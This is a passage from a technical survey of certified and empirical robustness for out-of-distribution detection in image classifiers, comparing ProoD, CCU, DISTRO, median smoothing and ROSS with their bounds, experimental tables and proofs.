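The bounds are nearly tight, so a more exact verifier could raise the low guarantees very little. Attacks on ProoD brought the AUC to within 1.4 points of the guaranteed value on every collection, and on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 they reached 17.4%, where the guarantee is 17.3%. The allowance for a fully fooled classifier is also realistic, because the attacks could come so close to the caps only by driving the classifier's confidence to nearly 100%.

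CIFAR-100 has the weakest guarantees, probably in large part because of the large shift. With 100 classes and a shift of 5, an unrelated image with a certified maximum of 0.3 before the shift has a cap of about 98.5% after it. An in-distribution photograph is certain to outrank that image only if its joint confidence is above 98.5%, and the classifier that has to supply this confidence gets more than a fifth of its answers wrong.

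Results are better on Restricted ImageNet than on either CIFAR task, which is surprising because its images have much higher resolution. Meinke and colleagues believe these were the first worst-case guarantees for unrelated images of that size. The nine kinds of animals in Restricted ImageNet may be easier to separate from cars and aircraft than the CIFAR classes are from other small photographs. Flowers are the hardest of the three natural collections, and some of Restricted ImageNet's own images show insects on flowers.

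On CIFAR-10, ProoD has a higher guaranteed AUC than the retrained GOOD-80 against house numbers (53.3% versus 43.4%) and about the same against CIFAR-100 (46.1% versus 47.1%). Its guaranteed AUC is much lower against classrooms (58.3% versus 70.6%) and smoothed noise (38.2% versus 72.9%). Meinke and colleagues call the two methods' guarantees comparable, with ProoD slightly worse, but this understates ProoD's deficit on classrooms and smoothed noise. ProoD is more accurate, by over seven points, and better at clean detection, with a clean AUC against CIFAR-100 of 89.8% versus 76.7% for GOOD-80.

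Meinke and colleagues also retrained ACET and ATOM, the two methods that attack unrelated images during training but provide no guarantee. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUC is higher than both methods' adversarial AUCs on every collection except smoothed noise. On CIFAR-100, ATOM withstood the attacks much better than ProoD, with adversarial AUCs between 50.3% and 80.7%, but its accuracy dropped to 68.32%. They suspect that a more sophisticated attack would lower those AUCs. *Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that researchers have no standard set of attacks and each test against their own, so adversarial AUCs from different papers are hard to compare.

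### The detector on its own

The detector alone has a higher guaranteed AUC than ProoD in every row of the table, by 11 to 44 points. A user who cared only about the worst case would do better to reject inputs by the detector's score alone, but clean detection would be much worse. Against CIFAR-100 photographs, the CIFAR-10 detector has a clean AUC of 62.9%, while a classifier with ordinary training reaches 90.0% without a detector. On smoothed noise, the CIFAR-100 detector has a clean AUC of 29.6%, which is worse than chance, so it usually rates the noise as more typical of the task than the task's own photographs.

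The detector's guaranteed AUC is less than ten points below its clean AUC on every collection. It separates even unperturbed images poorly, so attacks and loose bounds account for little of its weakness. Training for certification probably causes much of it. The detector has to keep its score low throughout the ball around every training image from OpenImages, including photographs of dogs and trucks, using features simple enough for interval bounds.

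Separating the two networks may also weaken detection. In their 2022 comparison of detection methods, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a plain two-way discriminator between in-distribution and unrelated images detects very well if it is trained jointly with a classifier. ProoD's detector cannot benefit from this because it trains alone and never learns from the class labels. No experiment in either paper distinguishes the loss due to certification from the loss due to separate training. A larger detector did not help, so adding capacity is unlikely to solve the problem.

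### Confidence far from the data

The negative output weights support a second guarantee, for inputs far from all training data. Hein and colleagues had proved that ordinary ReLU networks grow more confident as inputs move farther from the training data, and their proof shows what has to change to prevent this.

A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region the set of active neurons is fixed, so every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Now start from an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\beta$. The regions are convex, so this path cannot leave one and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many, the path eventually stays in one region for good. From then on each logit has the form

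$$f_k(\beta x) = \beta\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k,$$

and the class with the largest slope $v_k \cdot x$ pulls away from the others without limit. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the confidence is 88% at $\beta = 10$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 50$. The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights $v_k$ in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network. It then holds for almost every direction.

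The researchers multiplied images of uniform noise by a growing factor until a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 8.1. Most of the resulting pixel values lie outside the valid range, so these are no longer images. But when the researchers clipped the values to between 0 and 1, the network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of the results. Training with ACET reduced that share to 3.4% and raised the median factor to 45.3, but confidence still reached 99.9% when the noise was scaled far enough.

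Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, offered the first remedy with a proof, Certified Certain Uncertainty or CCU. It uses the same mixture of classifier and uniform distribution as ProoD, but derives the probability of being in-distribution from two density estimates:

$$p(\text{in} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}.$$

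Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians, which are trained jointly with the classifier. Every Gaussian for unrelated images must be wider than every Gaussian for in-distribution images. Far from the data both densities are tiny, but the in-distribution density shrinks much faster.

Suppose that, in one dimension, the in-distribution density has a standard deviation of 1 and the out-of-distribution density has a standard deviation of 2, both centred on zero. At zero, the in-distribution density is twice the out-of-distribution density, so $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is 0.67. This probability falls to 0.064 at a distance of 3 and 0.0002 at a distance of 5, where confidence with ten classes can be at most 10.02%. For any chosen margin, the proof also gives an explicit distance from the training data beyond which confidence stays within that margin of $1/K$.

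CCU can also bound confidence over a whole ball. The bound combines the highest in-distribution density in the ball with the lowest out-distribution density, even if the two occur at different points. In the one-dimensional example, for the ball of radius 1 around 5, combining the narrow density at 4 with the wide one at 6 gives a cap of 15.1%, while the true maximum confidence in the ball is 10.4%.

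Meinke and Hein tested these bounds around 200 images of uniform noise. For each image, they found the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times $1/K$, which is 11% for CIFAR-10. They then attacked other methods inside the same balls. Every attack on the outlier exposure classifier for CIFAR-10 reached a confidence above the median for real CIFAR-10 images. ACET withstood the attacks almost perfectly on CIFAR-10, but it has no proven bound. CCU's test error was close to that of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (5.8% against 5.6%) but higher on CIFAR-100 (25.9% against 23.3%).

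These balls use CCU's own distance measure, and its bounds do not yield useful bounds for $l_\infty$ balls. CCU gives no guarantee for unrelated photographs that resemble the task. Meinke and colleagues attribute this to the Gaussian bumps, which are too crude to describe complex images. ProoD's detector replaces the two densities and provides $l_\infty$ certificates around such photographs.

It also keeps a version of CCU's guarantee far from the data. As $\beta$ grows, the path $\beta x$ settles in a final region of the detector, where the last hidden layer has the form $\beta Ux + d$ with a fixed matrix $U$ and vector $d$. ReLU outputs cannot be negative, however large $\beta$ becomes, so no component of $Ux$ can be negative. If at least one component is positive, the corresponding neuron grows without limit. All the output weights are negative, so no other neuron can cancel its effect,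 and $g$ falls towards minus infinity. The detector's probability then goes to zero, and the joint probability of every class goes to $1/K$. If the output weights had mixed signs, $g$ could rise instead.

The theorem requires $Ux \neq 0$, meaning that at least one neuron in the last hidden layer keeps growing along the path. If none does, the detector's score levels off at a constant. If that constant is high, the detector would not suppress the classifier's growing confidence. Meinke and colleagues looked for such directions with 100 gradient searches, each maximizing the detector's score far from the origin. In every case, the score fell as they moved further out. They also reported no negative effect of the sign constraint on accuracy or detection. Unlike CCU's theorem, theirs gives no distance at which confidence becomes low. It only describes a limit at infinity, so it guarantees nothing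 directly for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

A similar test started from CIFAR-100 photographs and moved away in random directions. GOOD's confidence also fell to the uniform level, because all the neurons in its last hidden layer were inactive in every region examined. However, no theorem rules out a direction in which some of them become active.

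## The view that random noise can certify any trained model

ProoD can certify a rejection only through a detector small enough for interval bounds, and that detector is poor at separating in-distribution from out-of-distribution images even when they are unaltered. Randomized smoothing works on models of any size or architecture, without special training. It can certify a model's label and also bound its average or median score under noise.

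However, the certificate covers an $l_2$ ball instead of an $l_\infty$ ball, applies only to the smoothed score, and requires thousands of passes through the network. The model also has to handle noisy images, which ordinary classifiers do badly.

### Removing the noise before classification

Denoised smoothing addresses this last problem by putting a denoising network in front of the classifier. The two networks together count as one base classifier, so the certificate of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step, so they learn to denoise at many noise levels.

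During its training, a diffusion model sees images of the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\cdot\text{noise}$, where a larger step number $t$ means more noise. Smoothing adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ without shrinking the image. To match the two, the developer finds the step at which

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, and has the model estimate the clean image in a single step. The full step-by-step process gives sharper pictures but worse classification, because it adds fresh noise at every step and invents details that the original lacked. A single step returns a blurrier picture that is mostly faithful to the original.

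On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of test images at an $l_2$ radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. On CIFAR-10, it certified 63.0% at the same radius, or 65.5% after Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images. These were records in 2022. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) later developed the fine-tuning step, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) tested diffusion denoising on other tasks, such as estimating depth.

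"For free" in the title refers to training, and smoothing still lowers accuracy. The denoiser reduces the accuracy lost to smoothing but cannot restore the image information that the noise has destroyed. The CIFAR-10 classifier has an accuracy of 97.9% on ordinary images, but even after denoising, this falls to 88.1% with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and 77.0% with $\sigma = 0.5$. On ImageNet, accuracy falls from 88.6% to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and to 60.0% at $\sigma = 1$.

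### DISTRO puts a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier

A certified label does not guarantee low confidence on unrelated images, so Franco, Korth and colleagues combined the denoiser with ProoD to make DISTRO, presented in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. The classifier receives a noised and then denoised copy of the image, while ProoD's certified detector receives the image itself. ProoD's mixture formula then combines their outputs, so DISTRO keeps the $l_\infty$ certificate and the guarantee far from the data.

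The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages, and the AUCs are averages over several collections of unrelated images.

| Measure | ProoD | DISTRO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95.46 | 95.47 |
| Accuracy under attack, $l_\infty$ radius 2/255 | 2.69 | 73.34 |
| Accuracy under attack, $l_\infty$ radius 8/255 | 0.00 | 27.14 |
| Certified accuracy, $\sigma = 0.12$, any $l_2$ radius above zero | 33.92 | 82.77 |
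| Certified accuracy, $\sigma = 0.25$, any $l_2$ radius above zero | 13.50 | 65.63 |
| Clean AUC | 98.72 | 98.72 |
| Adversarial AUC, $l_\infty$ radius 0.01 | 64.22 | 83.24 |
| Guaranteed AUC, $l_\infty$ radius 0.01 | 59.56 | 59.53 |
| "Guaranteed AUC" reported for $l_2$ | 52.36 | 88.97 |

The denoiser accounts for nearly all the improvement on in-distribution images. An outlier exposure classifier with a denoiser in front of it, but no certified detector, had almost the same results, with 72.97% accuracy under the weaker attack and 82.26% certified accuracy at $\sigma = 0.12$.

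DISTRO's clean accuracy, which shows no loss, is very unlikely to have been measured at the same noise level as its certificates. A certificate with a radius above zero requires only that clearly more than half of the noisy copies be classified correctly, so the certified accuracy of 82.77% is close to the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy at $\sigma = 0.12$. Using these certificates therefore lowers accuracy by about 13 points at that noise level, and by about 30 points at $\sigma = 0.25$.

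On unrelated images, the denoiser raises the adversarial AUC by 19 points but does not change the $l_\infty$ guarantee. ProoD's bound already assumes a fully fooled classifier, so making the classifier harder to fool cannot improve that guarantee. The empirical gain is also uncertain because, as Franco and colleagues note, the random noise makes gradients unreliable and standard attacks much less effective. The gain shrank to 7 points when they retrained every method with the same 18-layer architecture, and to less than 3 points on CIFAR-100.

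### A theorem for the wrong inputs

DISTRO's reported $l_2$ guarantees rest on a new theorem. Let $p$ be the largest class probability after averaging over the noise. If $p$ is above one half, then at every point within the distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ the largest averaged probability is at most

$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proof limits how steeply an averaged score can rise. The slope in any direction is the mean of the product of the score and the noise in that direction, divided by $\sigma^2$. Because the score never exceeds 1, the slope is at most the mean absolute value of that noise divided by $\sigma^2$, which is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. Multiplying this maximum slope by the distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ and adding $p$ gives the bound.

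The theorem is of little use for detection. A good detector gives unrelated inputs low values of $p$, usually below one half, where the theorem does not apply. The bound reaches 1 at $p \approx 0.66$, and no probability can exceed 1, so the theorem limits confidence only for inputs with $p$ between 0.5 and about 0.66.

The restriction to $p > 1/2$ is also unnecessary. It comes from the certificate for a constant label, where the top class needs a majority, but the argument about the slope never uses it. At any distance $r$ and for any $p$, the averaged confidence is at most

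$$p + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{r}{\sigma}.$$

Even this is looser than it needs to be. The score lies between 0 and 1, so it can respond to noise in the direction of the move or against it, but not to both with opposite signs, and the true maximum slope is half as large. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) contains both the slope bound and a result that implies the usual smoothing bound for averaged scores, which is tighter:

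$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

This normal-distribution bound holds for every $p$, never exceeds 1, and is the tightest that can be derived from the average alone. The table gives both valid bounds at a distance of half the noise level, and the score calculated as in the DISTRO experiments.

| Averaged confidence $p$ | Slope bound | Normal-distribution bound | Score in the DISTRO experiments |
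|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.96 | 1.92 |

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, had already published the normal-distribution bound for confidence scores, along with a sharper one that uses the whole distribution of scores. Suppose half of the noisy copies of an unrelated image score 0.1 and half score 0.3. The normal-distribution bound uses only the average, 0.2, so it has to allow for the possibility that a fifth of the copies score 1 and the rest score 0. At $r/\sigma = 0.5$ it gives an upper limit of 0.37. The sharper bound uses the actual split of scores and gives $0.1 + 0.2\,\Phi(0.5) = 0.24$, ignoring sampling error. The theorem covers both upper and lower limits, but the experiments tested only lower ones, which show that confidence in the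 predicted class stays high.

### What the reported $l_2$ guarantee measures

Franco and colleagues applied their own theorem to both in-distribution and unrelated images, and used neither of the two bounds that hold for every $p$. They gave a score of 0 to every image with $p$ at or below one half, saying they could not bound it.

A missing certificate counts against the model in the $l_\infty$ results, but here it gives an unrelated image the best score it could have. The image with $p = 0.45$ in the table has a proven limit of 0.65, but the experiment counts it as 0. An in-distribution image with $p = 0.90$ gets 1.92, because the theorem adds its allowance for an attack to in-distribution images, which are not attacked in the definition of a guaranteed AUC. The allowance also covers a different radius for each image, since the radius grows with $p$.

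The resulting 88.97% shows that CIFAR-10 images get confident, consistent predictions under noise at $\sigma = 0.12$ more often than unrelated images do. This is useful evidence of separation at that noise level, but it is not a lower bound on DISTRO's worst-case AUC under attack.

Other entries in the same comparison support this reading. ATOM has an $l_2$ figure of 97.15%, higher than DISTRO's, yet its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 images is zero at the same noise level because any slight perturbation triggers its reject output. After retraining, ATOM is listed with a guaranteed $l_\infty$ false positive rate of 0% and a rate of 8.7% on unaltered images. These two rates conflict, because an upper limit on the worst case cannot be lower than the rate without any attack.

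It is also unclear whether $p$ is an average probability or a share of votes. The theorem concerns averages, but the experiments use a binomial test, which suits votes. For averaged probabilities, *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the sampling error of an average. The two values can differ widely. If a model gives "dog" a probability of 19% on every noisy copy of a chimpanzee image, and gives every other class less, the average for "dog" is 0.19 but its vote share is 1.

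Recomputing the scores with the normal-distribution bound would give a real $l_2$ guarantee, but only for rather small balls. The $l_\infty$ balls that GOOD and ProoD certify on CIFAR-10 extend to an $l_2$ distance of 0.55. For an unrelated image with $p = 0.2$, the upper bound on confidence at that distance is above 99.9% with $\sigma = 0.12$, 61% with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 39% with $\sigma = 1$. Covering the same balls therefore requires noise several times stronger than DISTRO's $l_2$ experiments used. Franco and colleagues suggest counting only certificates with a radius of at least 0.55, but with $\sigma = 0.12$ and 10,000 noisy copies, no image can reach a certified radius above about 0.38.

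Computing time is the other obstacle. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 images per second with their denoiser and classifier on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, the 10,000 copies used for DISTRO take about 12 seconds per image, and the 100,000 copies used in their own CIFAR-10 experiments take two minutes. On ImageNet, at 1.5 seconds per copy, 10,000 copies take about four hours per image. An interval bound, by comparison, takes about as long as two passes through the network.

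### The median instead of the average

A few noisy copies with extreme scores can pull an average far up. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proposed using the median instead. Their certificate says that if an attacker moves the input by at most $r$, the median score of the new noisy copies cannot exceed the score at the percentile

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

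of the original noisy copies. At $r/\sigma = 0.5$ this is the 69th percentile, at 1 the 84th, and at 2 the 98th. The reason is the same as for votes. Fix any threshold and ask what share of the noisy copies score below it. Moving the input can lower that share only at a limited rate, so a threshold that enough of the original copies stay below will still be above the median after the move. A matching lower percentile limits how far the median can fall.

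If 80% of the noisy copies of an unrelated image score 0.10 and 20% score 0.95, the average score is 0.27 and the median is 0.10. At $r/\sigma = 0.5$, the normal-distribution bound limits the average to 0.46, while the median is limited to the 69th percentile, which is still 0.10. At $r/\sigma = 1$, the average can rise only to 0.65, but the median's limit is now the 84th percentile, which is 0.95. The median gives the stronger guarantee until the relevant percentile reaches the high scores, at which point its limit jumps from 0.10 to 0.95.

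The median certificate also works for scores without a fixed range, such as logits, for which a bound on the average can be uninformative. A detector's median score is below the acceptance threshold when most noisy copies of the input score below it, so certifying that the median stays below the threshold also certifies a majority vote for "reject". Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, had used smoothing to certify such decisions for Dirichlet-based networks, which predict a distribution over possible class probabilities and use it to estimate uncertainty. They also attacked these networks to make unrelated inputs look certain and in-distribution inputs look uncertain.

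Chiang and colleagues developed median smoothing for object detection, the task of drawing labelled boxes around objects in a photograph, so their results do not show how well it certifies the rejection of unrelated images. Their guarantees were weak. YOLOv3, a standard network, had an average precision of 48.66% without smoothing and 32.04% with it, but the certified precision at an $l_2$ radius of 0.36 was only 4.18%. An attack lowered the share of objects found by 1.1%, so the bound is probably loose, though a stronger attack might have done more damage. The smoothed network also depended heavily on the denoiser, without which its precision fell to 9.49%.

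### ROSS uses the spread of the scores as well

The noisy copies also show how much the score varies around an input. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) expected this variation to be larger for unrelated images, where training has not shaped the model's output, than for in-distribution ones. They built a detector called ROSS on this idea. It works with any existing detection score and needs no retraining.

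ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of an input, normally with $\sigma = 0.1$. It takes their median $S_{\text{med}}$ and measures instability by the median absolute deviation $m$, which is the median distance of the scores from $S_{\text{med}}$. The final score is

$$S = \min(S_{95}, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0,\ S_{\text{med}} - S_{95})\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\right).$$

The gate $S_{95}$ is the median score that 95% of held-out in-distribution images exceed, and $\lambda$, normally 0.05, controls how much stability raises the score. Suppose the gate is 0.60. An input with a median of 0.50 keeps that score, however stable it is. An input with a median of 0.80 gets $0.60 + 0.20 \cdot 2 = 1.00$ if $m = 0.05$, and 1.80 if $m = 0.01$. Without the gate, stability would also raise the scores of unrelated images that score consistently low. Dividing the median by the instability, with no gate, gave an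 AUC of 39.02% on CIFAR-10, worse than chance.

The evidence that unrelated images have less stable scores than in-distribution images is mixed. On CIFAR-10, instability alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 70.45%. The AUC was only 34.35% on CIFAR-100 and 38.44% on ImageNet, which means the unrelated images tended to have the more stable scores. On these last two tasks, ROSS performed almost exactly like the plain median.

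Even on CIFAR-10, most of the performance comes from the median. The stability reward raised the clean AUC from 83.73% to 84.72% with GEN, a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, but lowered it from 87.49% to 84.42% with the energy score, which uses the logits. The false positive rate at 95% improved more with GEN, from 53.79% to 45.77%. But an input's final score exceeds $S_{95}$ exactly when its median does, so a developer who sets the threshold at $S_{95}$ gets the same decisions with or without the reward. The reward could have improved this rate only if the threshold used on the test images was somewhat higher than $S_{95}$.

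### Attacks in both directions

An attacker can raise the score of an unrelated image to get it accepted or lower the score of an in-distribution image to get it rejected. GOOD and ProoD certify only against the first attack. Stoica and colleagues tested both attacks, using 40 gradient steps. The table gives AUCs in percent on CIFAR-10, averaged over the collections of unrelated images. The base score is fDBD, which estimates how far an input lies from the classifier's decision boundaries. PRO, an earlier method, looks for a small perturbation that lowers the score and uses the lowered value.

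| $l_\infty$ radius and attack | fDBD | PRO with fDBD | ROSS with fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, raising | 69.51 | 74.88 | 81.02 |
| 2/255, lowering | 76.23 | 82.65 | 80.98 |
| 4/255, raising | 43.52 | 47.59 | 74.58 |
| 4/255, lowering | 58.89 | 72.38 | 74.34 |
| 8/255, raising | 17.86 | 19.62 | 58.81 |
| 8/255, lowering | 35.54 | 54.11 | 59.10 |

PRO helps much more against attacks that lower scores than against attacks that raise them, while ROSS works about equally well against both. Random noise is not aimed in the particular direction that an attack has to follow. At a radius of 8/255, however, the AUC is near 59%, which indicates little separation, and ROSS accepts 82% of the attacked unrelated images at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. On CIFAR-100 at the same radius, both AUCs are below 45%.

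The noise level controls the balance between clean detection and robustness, much as it does for the accuracy of smoothed classifiers. These are AUCs in percent on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the base score.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | No attack | Raising, 2/255 | Raising, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 77.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 79.34 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 78.78 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.71 | 50.46 |

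Clean performance at $\sigma = 0.1$ is more than six points lower than at the lowest noise level, a loss that Stoica and colleagues call minimal. At $\sigma = 0.25$, attacks achieve little because the noise has already removed most of the separation. The developer can preserve classification accuracy by smoothing only the detection score and letting the original classifier label the unaltered image. A denoiser might allow more noise at the same clean AUC, as it did for object detection, but it would increase the running time. ROSS takes only 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 9.6 for the base score alone, because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together.

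All of ROSS's robustness results are empirical. The attacks followed the gradient of the base score, not the gradient of ROSS's own score. In a separate test, a direct attack on ROSS averaged gradients over the noise. This attack was weaker, leaving the AUC about three points higher, but it used only five noisy copies and one radius, so a better attack on the complete score remains possible.

Median smoothing could supply a certificate for the median part of ROSS, but not at the radii in these tests. The smallest $l_\infty$ ball, 2/255, extends to an $l_2$ distance of 0.43, more than four times the noise level. A certificate at that distance would require a bound on the 99.999th percentile of the noisy scores, which takes about a million copies at 99.9% confidence. With 25 copies, the largest $l_2$ radius one can certify is about 0.07, which covers an $l_\infty$ radius of only about a third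 of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

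## What a robust detector adds to a robust classifier

The certificates discussed so far protect either the label of an in-distribution input or the rejection of an unrelated one. A deployed system may need both, and adding a detector also creates a new way for it to fail. An attacker can have three aims against a system that is able to reject inputs:

- Misclassification: altering a photograph of a dog so that the system accepts it as a truck.
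- Forced rejection: altering a photograph of a dog so that the system rejects it.
- Forced acceptance: altering a photograph of a chimpanzee so that the system accepts it as a dog.

The table shows which of these attacks each kind of system provably withstands, for the inputs on which its proof succeeds. It includes two approaches not yet described. A classifier with an abstain class has an extra output that it can give instead of a label. HALO (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trains one network against all three attacks but provides no proof about the result.

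| System | Misclassification | Forced rejection | Forced acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with certified labels and no option to reject | Certified | Cannot happen | Accepts every input |
| GOOD or ProoD | No certificate | No certificate | Certified |
| ProoD's detector with a certified classifier | Certified | No certificate | Certified |
| DISTRO | Certified ($l_2$) | No certificate | Certified ($l_\infty$) |
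| Certified classifier with an abstain class | Certified | Allowed | No certificate |
| Smoothed confidence, with the limits of Kumar and colleagues | Certified ($l_2$) | Certified ($l_2$) | Possible, but untested |
| ROSS | No certificate | Empirical robustness | Empirical robustness |
| HALO | Empirical robustness | Empirical robustness | Empirical robustness |

### ProoD's detector on a robust classifier

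Meinke and colleagues attached ProoD's detector to a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had trained to resist attacks on its labels. The classifier is an 18-layer residual network from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. It has no certificate but labels 58.5% of test images correctly under attack at an $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255. Meinke and colleagues kept the bias shift of 3 from their other CIFAR-10 model and retrained nothing.

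ProoD's formula preserves the ranking of the classes, so adding the detector changes neither clean accuracy, which stayed at 87.35%, nor accuracy under attacks that try to change the predicted label. But the detector cannot recover the accuracy that the classifier lost when it was made robust. ProoD with an ordinary classifier of the same depth reaches 94.99%, nearly eight points more.

The next table gives the detection results in percent at a radius of 0.01.

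| Unrelated images | System | Clean AUC | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Robust classifier alone | 82.7 | 75.3 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | With ProoD's detector | 82.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | Robust classifier alone | 90.0 | 84.0 | 0 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | With ProoD's detector | 90.4 | 84.5 | 17.9 |

On two other datasets, the guaranteed AUC was 18.8% and 10.3%, and the clean and adversarial AUCs again changed by half a percentage point or less.

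The robust classifier contributes far more than the detector against the attacks tried. ProoD with its ordinary classifier has an adversarial AUC of 46.8% against CIFAR-100. Using the robust classifier raises this to 75.6%, but the robust classifier alone reaches 75.3%. The detector's main contribution is a guaranteed AUC, which is much lower than with the ordinary classifier, where it was 46.1% against CIFAR-100 and 53.3% against house numbers.

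The guarantee probably weakens because adversarially trained classifiers tend to be less confident. This lowers the joint confidence on in-distribution images but not the certified upper bounds on confidence for unrelated images, so fewer pairs of in-distribution and unrelated images are guaranteed to rank in the right order.

The proof also ignores the classifier's robustness, because it allows for an attack that drives the classifier's confidence to 100%. If a second certificate capped that confidence at $q$ throughout the ball, and the detector's probability at $d$, the bound on joint confidence would fall to

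$$q\,d + \frac{1-d}{K}.$$

With ten classes, $d = 0.9$ and $q = 0.6$, this is 0.55 instead of 0.91. The robust classifier from RobustBench has no such certificate. The gap between its adversarial AUC of 75.6% and its guaranteed AUC of 14.3% may therefore reflect a good deal of robustness that nobody can yet prove, as well as some vulnerability that the attacks missed.

### Forcing the rejection of a real dog

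Even a certified classifier would leave the combined system open to forced rejection. Take a photograph of a dog to which the detector assigns a probability of 0.95 and the classifier a 90% probability of "dog". With ten classes, the joint confidence is

$$0.95 \cdot 0.9 + \frac{0.05}{10} = 0.86.$$

If an attacker pushes the detector's probability down to 0.2 without affecting the classifier, the joint confidence falls to $0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26$. "Dog" is still the top class, so the classifier's certificate holds and the image would count toward certified accuracy. But a system that rejects predictions below 50% confidence rejects the image.

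ProoD allows such attacks because its training uses proven bounds only around out-of-distribution images. In principle, training could also use them around in-distribution images, by replacing the detector's score on each one with an IBP lower bound. The detector would then have to keep its score high around dogs and low around chimpanzees.

There is a limit to what any such detector can achieve. Suppose it accepts an input when its score $g$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and that an in-distribution image $x$ and an unrelated image $z$ are no more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Their midpoint

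$$m = \frac{x+z}{2}$$

is then within $\epsilon$ of both. Certifying the acceptance of $x$ requires $g(m) > t$, and certifying the rejection of $z$ requires $g(m) \le t$. No detector can satisfy both conditions, whatever its size or training.

Certifying only the rejection of unrelated images requires less separation in the data. It conflicts with clean data only when $x$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $z$. Protecting both clean and unrelated images therefore doubles the required separation.

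If every in-distribution image is more than $2\epsilon$ from every unrelated one, a robust detector exists. It accepts an input if the nearest in-distribution image is closer than the nearest unrelated one. An image moved by at most $\epsilon$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its original and more than $\epsilon$ from every image of the other kind, so the decision cannot change. This argument does not show how to learn the detector from finitely many images, and the same is true of the similar classifier of Yang and colleagues.

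At the radius of 0.01 used for CIFAR-10, overlap probably affects only near-duplicates. The balls around two images overlap only if no pixel differs by more than 0.02, and Yang and colleagues found that images from different CIFAR-10 classes are at least 0.21 apart. For handwritten digits and letters at a radius of 0.3, the balls overlap whenever no pixel differs by more than 0.6, and some pairs may well be that close.

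For photographs, training is likely to be the larger obstacle. A detector certified on both sides is a certified two-class classifier, with the classes "belongs to the task" and "unrelated". GOOD and ProoD avoid much of the loss of accuracy that certification usually causes because they need tight bounds only around unrelated images. A detector certified on both sides would lose that advantage. ProoD's detector already separates unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images poorly, with an AUC of 62.9%, and the additional constraint would probably make it worse.

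### Certificates that allow rejection

One way to avoid this difficulty is to count rejecting an attacked image as a success. Sheikholeslami, Rezaabad and Kolter (2021) did this by adding an abstain class to a certified classifier. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) extended the method to several abstain classes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*.

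Let $y$ be the true class, $a$ the abstain class and $k$ any wrong class. The certificate requires, for every $k$,

$$\min_{x' \in B}\ \max\bigl(f_y(x') - f_k(x'),\ f_a(x') - f_k(x')\bigr) \ge 0.$$

At every point in the ball, either the true class or the abstain class must score at least as high as the wrong class, so the network may give the correct label at one point and abstain at another. Abstaining on an unaltered image still lowers clean accuracy.

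Bounding the two margins separately can fail to prove this condition. Suppose both depend on one hidden neuron $h$, which IBP places between 0 and 1:

$$f_y - f_k = 1 - 2h, \qquad f_a - f_k = 2h - 0.5.$$

The true class's margin can fall to $-1$ and the abstain class's margin to $-0.5$, so neither margin alone gives a certificate. But their average is 0.25 for every value of $h$. The larger of two numbers is never below their average, so at least one margin is always positive and the certificate holds. The verifier therefore searches for a weighted average of the margins that is provably nonnegative throughout the ball. With several abstain classes, it searches over one weight for each of them and one for the true class.

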